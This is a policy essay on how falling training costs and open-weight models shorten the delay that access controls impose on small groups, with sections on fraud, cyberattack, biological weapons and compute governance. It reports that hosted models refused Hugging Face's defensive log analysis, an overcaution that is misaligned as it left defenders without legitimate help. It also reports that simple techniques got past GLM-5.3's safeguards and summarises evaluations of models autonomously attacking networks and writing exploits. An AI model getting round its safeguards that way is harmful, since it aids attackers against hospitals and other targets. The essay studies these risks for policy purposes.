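The defender takes 1/μ years on average and the adversary 1/λ. With a one-year head start, the defender has a 70% chance of success if it needs about five months and the adversary needs about a year. If the defender needs two years and the adversary three months, the chance is 11%, and even an unlimited head start would not raise it noticeably. These rates are illustrative, and Commey stresses that nobody has measured the real ones.

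An attacker can also fail many times and needs to succeed only once. If defences stop 98% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts still has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. A stronger defensive model may therefore lower the success rate of each attempt but still leave a persistent attacker with a realistic chance of success.

Access controls sometimes keep strong models from defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's security team wanted to use AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Commey reports that the hosted models the team tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it ran itself. One incident does not show how often this happens, but a defender gets no advantage from a provider's better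 model if that provider refuses to help.

### Fraud and disinformation

Small models may already be good enough for many frauds. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, used results from a public leaderboard to average the scores of more than 5,000 open models on six tests. It then tracked how large a model had to be to reach a given average. To avoid relying on a single unusually efficient model, it took the 25th percentile of size among the models that reached that average. The size needed for an average of 35% fell about tenfold in a year.

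The highest score on that leaderboard was 52%, so the trend covers only modest abilities, though those may be all a fraudster needs. Puri also warns that developers may have tuned models to the tests.

He then estimated the computing needed for disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes. He broke real past campaigns into pieces of text, images and audio, and measured the computing each piece required on a V100, an older Nvidia chip. He also varied details such as model size, image resolution and message length. He modelled the disinformation case on a campaign of 50,000 to 100,000 posts around the Brexit vote. A single V100 or high-end Apple desktop chip could handle most campaigns. Ten V100s, available second-hand for thousands of dollars, would have covered even his highest estimates.

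These results concern the cost of producing the material. Puri assumed models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. He acknowledges that it is "not totally proven" that such models could run the campaigns successfully, but expects that they soon will if they cannot already. Some of the research he cites supports him. In one study, models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more persuasive on political questions than a human control group and as persuasive as many larger models. In another, people identified deepfake faces only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

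The threshold for danger is close to fixed when the target is a person without technical help, because people don't get better at recognising a cloned voice each time a company trains a stronger model. It is relative to the frontier when a message has to get past a spam filter or a bank's fraud checks. The threshold for disinformation is also partly relative, because campaigns compete with everyone else for limited attention.

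Fraud therefore fits much of the fourth premise, but a single fraud is usually not the grave harm the premise concerns. The damage comes from repetition, and fraudsters with larger budgets can reach more victims. Refusing access to the strongest hosted models will do little to prevent frauds that need only a small downloadable model.

### Cyberattack

Defenders have the best chance to benefit from stronger models in cybersecurity, because the same skill that helps attackers find flaws can help defenders find and fix them. In a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system found 77% of the artificial flaws in 54 million lines of code and patched 61%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Google's Big Sleep agent found its first flaw in real software in late 2024. But *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) judges that frontier AI tools remain unreliable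 and hard to build safely into working systems.

Unreliability is a bigger problem for defenders than for attackers, because an attacker can retry after a failure, while a faulty patch might shut down a hospital's computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that defenders find it hard to adopt AI tools in critical sectors because there are no standard quality checks for them, a constraint attackers don't face. Hospitals are already slow to install ordinary patches. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that checks flaws found with AI and passes them to the organisations at risk. It has published no figures on how quickly those organisations fix the flaws.

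*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) disputes that attackers have an inherent advantage. It describes contests in which AI agents attacked each other's systems while defending their own. When a successful defence also had to keep the system running, there was no statistically significant difference between attack and defence. This is some evidence against such an advantage, but it does not prove that the two sides are equal. The agents also competed under shared rules, and a real hospital cannot redesign its systems to fit them.

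*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's warning that the shorter gap leaves defenders less time to prepare.

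The gap seems larger for the most difficult attacks. AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning each of 41 flaws in a component of the Chrome browser into a working attack. The leading US models averaged about 76%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 was far behind them and failed at the hardest levels. The article also reports that it was the strongest open-weight model tested and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping.

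How much defenders gain therefore depends on the target. A company that maintains a browser can search its code with the newest models and send out a fix quickly, so an attacker with an older model faces a relative threshold. An organisation that takes a year to install the fix can be attacked with any model able to exploit the known flaw, so its threshold is effectively fixed until it does. A small group that only needs some vulnerable hospital or utility can look for the one slowest to install fixes.

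### Biological weapons

A better model helps a defender least when the defence has to be manufactured and delivered. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. Puri adds that it may be much easier to design and release a biological weapon than to produce and distribute a vaccine. In the notation above, *s* includes the time to test, make and distribute the vaccine, which could be far longer than the few months by which open-weight models trail the frontier.

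The threshold for a biological attack is close to fixed. It depends on whether a model gives a group enough help to make and release a biological agent, and a better model in a government laboratory does not reduce that help. The relevant model might even be small and specialised, since several biological models are cheap enough for a small group to train or adapt.

Knowing where a fixed threshold lies is much harder. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that leading models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. It puts open models four to eight months behind the leading ones overall. If answering such questions were enough to make a model dangerous, open models would already be at or near the threshold. But making a weapon takes more than good answers, as Aum Shinrikyo's failed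 attempts to make biological weapons suggest.

A test of written answers cannot show whether a model would make up for the practical judgement that Aum lacked. The threshold could be at the level of today's open models, well above it, or beyond anything that advice alone can provide. Of the harms considered here, a biological attack is still the strongest case for the fourth premise, because it could be grave and a defender's better model offers little protection once it has begun.

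## How long access controls delay a small group

Suppose the first developer spends *C* dollars to reach some capability, and the cost of matching it then falls by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years, a match costs *C* ÷ *g*^*t*. A group with a budget of *B* can afford one when that cost has fallen to *B*, so it has to wait

*T* = ln(*C*/*B*) ÷ ln *g*

years. If nobody publishes a comparable model in the meantime, *T* is roughly how long a provider can keep the capability from the group by refusing it access.

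The table gives *T* in years when *C* is $1 billion, which is somewhat more than a leading model costs today. The rows cover the range of estimates for how fast better methods cut the compute needed. The first number in each cell is *T* if compute prices stay the same. The number in brackets is *T* if they double every year, which halves *g*.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | $1 million | $10 million | $100 million |
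|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.3 (17.0) | 4.2 (11.4) | 2.1 (5.7) |
| 6-fold | 3.9 (6.3) | 2.6 (4.2) | 1.3 (2.1) |
| 10-fold | 3.0 (4.3) | 2.0 (2.9) | 1.0 (1.4) |
| 20-fold | 2.3 (3.0) | 1.5 (2.0) | 0.8 (1.0) |
| 60-fold | 1.7 (2.0) | 1.1 (1.4) | 0.6 (0.7) |

A group with a tenth of the money waits about two years longer at the threefold rate, one year longer at the tenfold rate and nine months longer at the twentyfold rate. An error in *C*, the first developer's spending, matters much less. If the first developer spent $2 billion, the wait would be about seven and a half months longer at the threefold rate and less than three months longer at the twentyfold rate. Most of the uncertainty comes from *g*, the rate at which the cost falls, since the $10 million group waits more than four years at the slowest rate and more than one at the fastest.

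The longest waits in brackets are unrealistic. If the price of an hour on a chip doubled every year for 11 years, it would be more than 2,000 times today's price, far beyond even Dwarkesh's tenfold scenario. A tenfold rise would lengthen the wait as much as cutting the group's budget to a tenth.

### What the formula leaves out

*C* and *B* must cover the same expenses. If *C* is the cost of the final training run alone, and the group can spend only a third of its money on that run, the wait grows by a year if costs fall threefold a year, and by a little over four months if they fall twentyfold a year.

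Some costs do not fall as methods improve. If these fixed costs are *F*, the group has *B* − *F* left for compute. A group with $1 million that pays for one engineer for a year ($330,000) and two servers to run a large model for a year ($549,000) would have $121,000 left. The smaller compute budget adds almost two years to the wait at the threefold rate and more than eight months at the twentyfold rate. If *F* is larger than *B*, the group never gets its model, however cheap compute becomes.

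The formula gives the date when a group can afford to start building a model, and the work itself takes more time. Arcee needed six months for its four models. At the sixtyfold rate, the $100 million group can afford a matching model after less than seven months, so building it might take about as long as the wait.

The formula does not include skill. It equates buying enough compute with having a model, but a team that cannot fix a failing training run may spend its whole budget without producing one.

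Finally, *g* may not be constant. If better methods save less in small runs, costs might fall tenfold a year until a match costs $10 million and only threefold a year after that. The $1 million group would then wait 4.1 years instead of 3.

All of these omissions make the true wait longer than *T*. But the formula can overstate the wait for a group that wants one narrow capability, because the group does not have to match the whole model, so its effective *C* may be well below $1 billion.

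### Waiting for somebody to publish a model

In 2026 a group could usually get a comparable model sooner by waiting for someone else to publish one. Epoch AI finds that since January the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The average gap was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so the lag in months probably depends a good deal on how it is measured.

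The lag also depends on the capability. AISI's range of four to seven months for cyber skills combines results from two kinds of test. On short tasks that each test one skill, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long attack by itself, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it rests on fewer tests. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as a model from six months earlier, but matched one from four months earlier in cyber skills. Both institutes' figures are weak evidence about the lag in biology.

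The lag is short because the companies that publish these models are much better equipped than a small group. They have also caught up faster than the formula implies. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-5. If the compute needed fell tenfold a year, a developer in that position would need just over a year to catch up. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 in less than six months. Epoch AI labels its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative, and this one pair of models may not be typical. But a small group could download Kimi K2.5 on the day Moonshot published it, whatever the group's budget.

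The group still has to run the model. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Storing them at one byte each would take at least five servers with eight H100s apiece, which cost about $157 an hour at November's median price, or $1.4 million a year. The $1 million group could not keep the model running all year, but it could rent the servers for a few weeks when needed. Other open models are much cheaper to use. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attempt at one of its simulated attacks cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices, compared with about $85 for the closed models they resembled.

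A group's own training therefore determines when it gets a capability in only two situations. The first is when nobody publishes a comparable model. Some developers that publish models already withhold others. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus and Meta's Muse Spark as available only through the companies' own services. If Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek all withheld their best models, the waits in the table would matter again for every capability that already-downloaded models lack.

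A small group might have reason to train a model from scratch if the published models lack the capability it wants, perhaps because their developers filtered the relevant material out of the training data. Even then, the group would probably try adapting a published model first, since adaptation costs far less.

### Which actor, which harm, and how much difference

There is no single date when access controls will stop mattering. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* claims that, because capable models can now run on local hardware, the detection of misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons "has gone out the window". That is true of somebody who runs a capable enough model on their own machines, but not of the many people who still use hosted models, or of somebody who needs an ability that no downloadable model has.

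In the earlier example of a $1 billion capability, training costs fall tenfold a year and no comparable model is published. A group with $100 million could afford to train a match after one year, a group with $10 million after two, a group with $1 million after three, and a person with $10,000 after five. Eighteen months after the capability appears, refusing access therefore no longer holds back the group with $100 million, but it still holds back nearly everybody else.

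How much access controls protect people depends on the type of harm. Suppose one rich group and 1,000 individuals would each try to misuse a model, and a control stops 950 of the individuals but not the group. Attempts would fall from 1,001 to 51. That would be a large benefit against fraud, where the damage adds up over many victims. But it might leave most of the danger of a biological attack, because the group also has money for a laboratory and staff.

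A control can raise the cost of an attack, delay it, or make it more likely that somebody notices. Once a good enough model is public, the effect on cost disappears first. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave a small version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 public information about two known flaws, including one in Chrome. The model combined them into a working exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to take over or damage a system. This took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of model time, and cost $20.40. Being refused by Anthropic or OpenAI would hardly raise the cost of such an attack.

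Access controls may still matter for harder attacks. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The tests were not identical, so the exact gap is uncertain. But an attacker who needs the stronger model has to access it through OpenAI, which can refuse or log the requests.

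Somebody who asks a hosted model for help with a weapon risks detection, because the request leaves a record that the provider may notice and report. Once a downloadable model is good enough, a careful group can avoid leaving that record. Less careful people may keep using the hosted service because it is easier, and the provider can still catch some of them.

### Preparing for the spread or preventing it

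Toner argues for treating the delay as time to adapt, starting with a comparison to nuclear weapons. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb kept shrinking. Governments could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks permanent control of AI models would likewise require watching more and more people, because a capability that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip a couple of years later.

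The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* considers nuclear controls somewhat enforceable because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. It notes that those controls have still required an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. By contrast, anyone with a file of model weights can copy it at almost no cost.

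Toner wants governments to use the delay to build defences, many of which do not involve AI. For cyberattacks, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best models into widely used security software, and planning how to recover from a large attack. For biological attacks, her examples include screening DNA orders, working on broad-spectrum antivirals and a universal flu vaccine, stockpiling protective equipment, and monitoring disease. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these as illustrations.

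She would lengthen the delay by keeping new models private for a while and by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier, so that preparation starts before the first model has them. In 2025 she thought the time for adapting to models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun, partly because OpenAI had said its models were close to providing that help.

The opposing case is strongest where building a defence takes longer than the delay lasts. Heim and Pilz also want governments to prepare for the spread of dangerous capabilities. For capabilities that heavily favour attackers, though, they want governments to develop ways to delay the spread substantially, possibly including tighter control over access to compute, before those capabilities appear. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang go further, and would try to keep models with such capabilities from terrorists indefinitely.

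Toner thinks adaptation is the better focus, but she concedes a lot to this view. She is pessimistic about how society would fare if AI progress is very fast, or if several threats arrive within a few years. She also worries that new techniques could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking.

Toner finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want to delay open releases by a year or two, which she also supports. The two sides mainly disagree about whether governments should extend the delay if defences are not ready, and how much intrusion they should accept to do so. The answers depend partly on how long a delay is achievable, and a case from 2026 gives some evidence of that.

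### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to a group of large companies and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Mythos #2* that Anthropic also committed $100 million in free credits. Anthropic had already used the model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

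AISI's tests supported the claim that Mythos Preview was unusually capable. One test simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-protected one.

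The restriction on Mythos withheld less than Anthropic's demonstrations suggested. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes an experiment in which the security company AISLE gave other models the pieces of code that contained some of Anthropic's showcased flaws, whereas Mythos had to search whole programs. All eight models found the flaw in one piece, including an open-weight model that uses only 3.6 billion parameters for each token, but results on another piece varied widely. The experiment suggests that ordinary models could already recognise many flaws when given the right code, and that the restriction mainly held back the ability to find and exploit flaws without such help.

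#### When others matched the model

The table compares Mythos Preview with later models, using results from Digital Today, Kumari and the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

| Release in 2026 | Model | Access | Comparison with Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 | Hosted | 71.4% on AISI's hardest short tasks, against 68.6%; completed the 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts, against 3 |
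| 16 June | GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | Reached step 11 of the attack on average, against 22 |
| Late July | Kimi K3 | Open-weight | Reached step 17 on average; completed the attack in 1 of 10 attempts |
| About the end of August | GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | Produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 |

OpenAI's hosted model GPT-5.5 roughly matched Mythos Preview about two weeks after Mythos Preview was announced, but attackers still faced a delay because OpenAI could refuse or log their requests. For a group that needs its own copy, the relevant model is GLM-5.3, whose weights came out a little less than five months after the announcement. This was sooner than Anthropic had expected. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reported in July that the company thought many others would develop such models within six to 12 months. The head of technology at the security company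 Semgrep told SC Media at the time that no open-weight model came close to Mythos at producing working exploits.

The difference between 50 and 56 successes is too small to show that either model is better. But this was one test of one skill, on flaws in a single component of Chrome. According to The Straits Times, NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far but put it about four months behind the leading American systems. On the exploit test, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 scored 78.0%, according to Z.ai's own figures, which nobody had independently verified when CNA reported them in *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*.

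Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It also said it would offer the most sensitive functions only to verified users. These measures did little once the weights were public. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Irregular also found that the model refused none of the offensive tasks in Irregular's own tests.

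#### What defenders fixed in the meantime

Fasano and colleagues say the restricted release let trusted defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, some of which had been there for a long time. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a flaw that a web page could trigger with a table of more than 65,535 rows. Fuzzing, which feeds a program random inputs to make it fail, had missed the flaw for years.

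However, 10,000 is the number of flaws found, and each stays dangerous until its developer writes a fix and users install it. Publishing a fix can also help attackers, who can study what changed. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview built working exploits from eight of 18 recent Firefox fixes without human help. The model also produced eight full attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, without the source code. Anyone slow to install a fix is therefore in more danger than before.

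A delay of about five months helps some defenders much more than others. In Commey's model, a defender has the same chance of finishing in any given week. On that assumption, an organisation that needs one month on average has a 99% chance of finishing within 4.7 months. The chance falls to 61% for one that needs five months and 18% for one that needs two years. A browser maker might need about a month, while many hospitals probably need closer to two years.

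Defenders also missed flaws, even after months of using Mythos Preview on major browsers. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers, working with GLM-5.3, then found several unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Nobody knows how many such flaws remain, so the 10,000 discoveries cannot show how much safer the software became.

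#### Whether the delay was worth it

Lambert argued in the autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos Preview in April. His evidence was that little seemed to have changed more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3. He expected more attacks after such a release, but thought they would be an acceleration of existing trends.

Lambert then became less sure. October brought so many disclosures of critical vulnerabilities that people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he largely stands by his argument but says he is nervous about it and that "fine" may be the wrong word. He notes that an attacker who finds an exploit must still get it to a victim, and that the people repairing software appear to be coping, though under strain.

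His original evidence is hard to interpret because GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent almost five months using Mythos Preview to look for flaws. A quiet September might mean that the danger was exaggerated or that the delay had worked. October's disclosures are also hard to interpret, because the count includes flaws that defenders found and reported as well as attacks.

For cyberattacks, the case supports Toner on the whole. One company's restriction gave defenders a few extra months, which they used to find flaws that attackers would otherwise have been more likely to find first. But Project Glasswing covered only part of what she recommends, and it helped the makers of major software more than the hospitals and utilities that have to install the fixes. Z.ai made a related complaint, arguing that smaller security teams and open-source developers should also have such tools.

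Her worry about sudden improvements in downloadable models also proved justified. Z.ai says on its page for *GLM-5.3* that the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. It also says the cyber skills developed faster than it expected. The base, which is the expensive part of a model that could rival Mythos Preview at writing exploits, had therefore been available for download since June, more than two months before the finished model was.

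Anthropic kept its weights private, but Z.ai still developed a model with similar skills and published that model's weights. A policy to delay access for longer would also have had to stop Z.ai, and every other developer close behind, from publishing their weights.

None of this tests the argument about biological weapons, where the case for prevention is stronger because vaccines take much longer to produce than software fixes. If a model with a dangerous biological capability appeared before defences were ready, an extra year or two of delay could be very valuable. That delay would depend on every developer capable of building such a model restricting access to it, including those that now publish their weights.

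## Controls that remain when no model provider is involved

A group with its own copy of a model no longer needs the model's provider, but it still depends on other people. It has to rent or buy chips, and a group planning a biological attack also needs data, DNA and a working laboratory. Cheaper training makes chip suppliers easier to avoid but does much less to reduce the need for a laboratory.

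### Customer checks by cloud companies

A small group would probably rent its chips, and Pilz and colleagues think that a few cloud companies own a large share of the world's AI compute. These companies can refuse customers, as Amazon's cloud business did when it stopped serving the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. To decide whom to refuse, they can run "know your customer" (KYC) checks, as banks do, to establish who their customers are, who owns them and perhaps what they want the chips for.

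In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024) traces the proposal to a Trump administration executive order of January 2021 and a Biden administration order of October 2023. It was still a proposal in March 2025, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Supporters were still calling for such a rule in 2026. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that it would close a gap that had let Chinese entities use restricted chips undetected. The Cloud Security Act, a bill introduced in June, is less strict than the proposed rule because it would let cloud companies report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries but not require them to, according to *US Cloud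 Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

A binding US rule on remote access to advanced AI chips took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, said it wanted to stop foreign companies from getting around those controls by renting chips in third countries (BIS, 2026). BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It had also backed a bill to give it authority over remote access, and the House passed that bill by 369 votes to 22 in January, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports. BIS issued its rule before the bill became law, which may leave the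 rule open to challenge in court.

Under the rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will give certain foreign companies large amounts of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes these as companies based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, or with a parent company based there. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) puts the number of embargoed countries at 22, including China, Russia and Iran. The exporter must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers and their owners. The licence requirement starts at the combined power of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

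This rule would do little to stop most small groups. It does not restrict renting chips to a group based in Germany, for example. It would also miss many small groups in the listed countries, because 750 H100s running at 40% of peak speed can perform 2.3 × 10^24 operations in three months, nearly twice as many as a group with $10 million could afford for its final training run. The rule may still help indirectly, since data centre operators who have to know who owns their customers are more likely to notice a suspicious one.

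Falling costs weaken customer checks because smaller orders attract less attention. An order for 1,200 chips for three months is unusual. If better methods cut the compute needed tenfold, a group that would have ordered 1,200 chips needs only 120, and after another tenfold cut it needs 12. A cloud company could still refuse a known terrorist who wanted 12 chips, but only if it checked the identity of such small customers. A group running the disinformation campaigns that Puri modelled would not need a cloud company.

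### Thresholds set in FLOP

Some AI laws apply only to models whose training took more than a set amount of compute. Such thresholds appeal to policymakers, according to Kembery's *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024), because few companies exceed them, so regulators can leave small developers alone. Compute is also a rough guide to a model's capability that regulators can use before the model is finished. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set its threshold for the strictest duties on general-purpose models at 10^25 FLOP. In the US, the proposed FRONTIER Act would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The bill's sponsors were still revising it in late November.

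Suppose training a model with some dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP, and lawmakers set a threshold at that level. If better methods cut the compute needed tenfold each year, developers can soon train models with the same ability below the threshold. The table shows how far lawmakers would have to lower the threshold to keep up, assuming $3.92 per H100-hour and 40% of peak speed.

| Years | Threshold needed | Compute cost of a run that size | H100s needed for three months | Existing models that it would begin to cover |
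|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | $270 million | 32,000 | Only the largest |
| 1 | 10^25 FLOP | $27 million | 3,200 | GPT-4 |
| 2 | 10^24 FLOP | $2.7 million | 320 | Evo 2, Olmo 3 32B |
| 3 | 10^23 FLOP | $270,000 | 32 | Qwen3-30B-A3B |

After two years, the threshold would cover a biology model from a research institute and a language model from a nonprofit. After three, it would cover anyone who used 32 chips for three months, including many people doing ordinary academic and commercial work. If the compute needed fell only threefold a year, each tenfold reduction would take about two years instead of one.

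Kembery points out that small teams may object to reporting duties similar to those of a much larger company. Supporters of thresholds say governments should adjust them over time, but he finds it unclear what evidence or procedure governments would use. A government that waits for proof that smaller models are dangerous will probably lower the threshold too late, but lowering it in advance will burden many harmless projects.

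*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers how governments could keep the option of halting AI development. Barnett works at MIRI, which has proposed an international agreement to do this by banning training above a threshold and gathering AI chips in monitored data centres. As training methods improved, governments would have to monitor ever smaller clusters. If a single consumer chip were enough to train a dangerous model, Barnett thinks this approach would probably become infeasible. He therefore expects any halt longer than a few months to also require limits on AI research. One way to enforce these limits would be to track researchers and regularly interview them about their work, which is far more intrusive than asking a large company to report a training run.

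Even the lowest threshold in the table, 10^23 FLOP, would not cover a group that adapts a downloaded model. Training DeepSeek-R1 on a billion more tokens takes about 2.2 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 450 times less. A training threshold also doesn't cover people who only run a published model. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 chips or more to train but only a few to run. He concludes that containing a dangerous model after its release would be much harder than preventing its training.

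Lawmakers can also set a threshold in money. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the US government order companies to slow down or shut down their most powerful systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would cover systems whose training cost more than $100 million in compute at US cloud prices. At $2 per H100-hour, that sum buys 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but at November's $3.92 it buys only 3.7 × 10^25. The rise in rents made the proposed threshold stricter, and cheaper chips would loosen it. Better methods weaken it too, as they do a threshold in FLOP. The bill would also apply only if an operator offering the system to others had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, so it would not cover a group that trained a model for its own use.

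### Training spread over many sites

Governments can find training runs more easily when the chips are in one place. Barnett says relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power, and a few factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips. But a developer can spread a run over several sites. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish distributed training, which uses several clusters, from decentralised training, which relies on contributions from a community. In distributed training on rented chips, each cloud company may see only its part of the run, so the companies would need to share information to recognise the whole run. In decentralised training, there may be no single company for a regulator to approach.

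The public runs of this kind have been small. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes earlier work reporting that start-ups had pretrained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. If the largest of these was trained on 1 trillion tokens, it would have taken about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. That is less than a hundredth of GPT-4's compute and about half of what a group with $1 million could use for its own final training run. At that scale, the method was far from producing a leading model, though other developers may have gone further since.

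Researchers disagree about whether governments could detect a large secret training run. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concludes that a developer would be highly unlikely to keep one hidden, but it assumes an international agreement under which governments register every cluster larger than 16 H100s, track chips, protect whistleblowers and carry out inspections. No such agreement exists in 2026, so the conclusion does not currently apply. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) recommends similar measures, along with financial investigation.

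*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is more sceptical, warning that governments could lose the ability to detect leading training runs within a decade if distributed training keeps growing. It also cites Mueller, who argues that AI compute is just distributed computing and that governing it would require total control over computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best. His argument is strongest against policing all AI work. Finding only the largest runs is much easier because they need so many chips and people.

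*Is a pause enforceable?* suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, a size below which the government can't police training runs. If a government could enforce its rules down to 10^24 FLOP, and a dangerous model needed 10^26 today, a tenfold yearly fall in the compute required would bring that model to the breakdown point in two years. Better tracking of chips could lower the breakdown point. Congress was moving toward better tracking in December 2026, when leaders agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs the bills, wants the government to know which country each exported chip goes to. Like the November rule, the bills are aimed mainly at China.

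Distributed training matters less for small groups than for states and large companies. A group with $10 million needs about 390 H100s for its final run, and that run would fall far below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The group can rent the chips in one place without breaking any training limit, so it doesn't need to distribute the work. MIRI's proposed agreement would change that by covering such a cluster, and even the 40 chips that a group with $1 million might use.

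### Hazardous biological data

Cheaper chips and better methods won't give a group access to unpublished laboratory results. If a dangerous capability depends on scarce data, controlling that data could therefore remain useful even after training becomes cheap. Maiwald and colleagues argued this for viral sequences, which they needed even though retraining their protein model cost less than $80.

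Restricting access to genetic sequences that are already public would achieve little, because people have copied them many times. Restrictions make more sense for new and unusually hazardous data, such as measurements of how particular genetic changes affect a virus's ability to spread. Database operators could release such data only to researchers whose identity and purpose they had checked. Because this controls access to the data instead of the model, it applies equally to a group that trains its own model. As with controls on model weights, one leaked copy could make these restrictions useless.

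The main objection is that legitimate researchers need the same data. People who design vaccines or track outbreaks, for example, may need models trained on viral proteins. Checks would also take time, which matters most during an epidemic, and researchers outside well-known institutions could find it harder to qualify.

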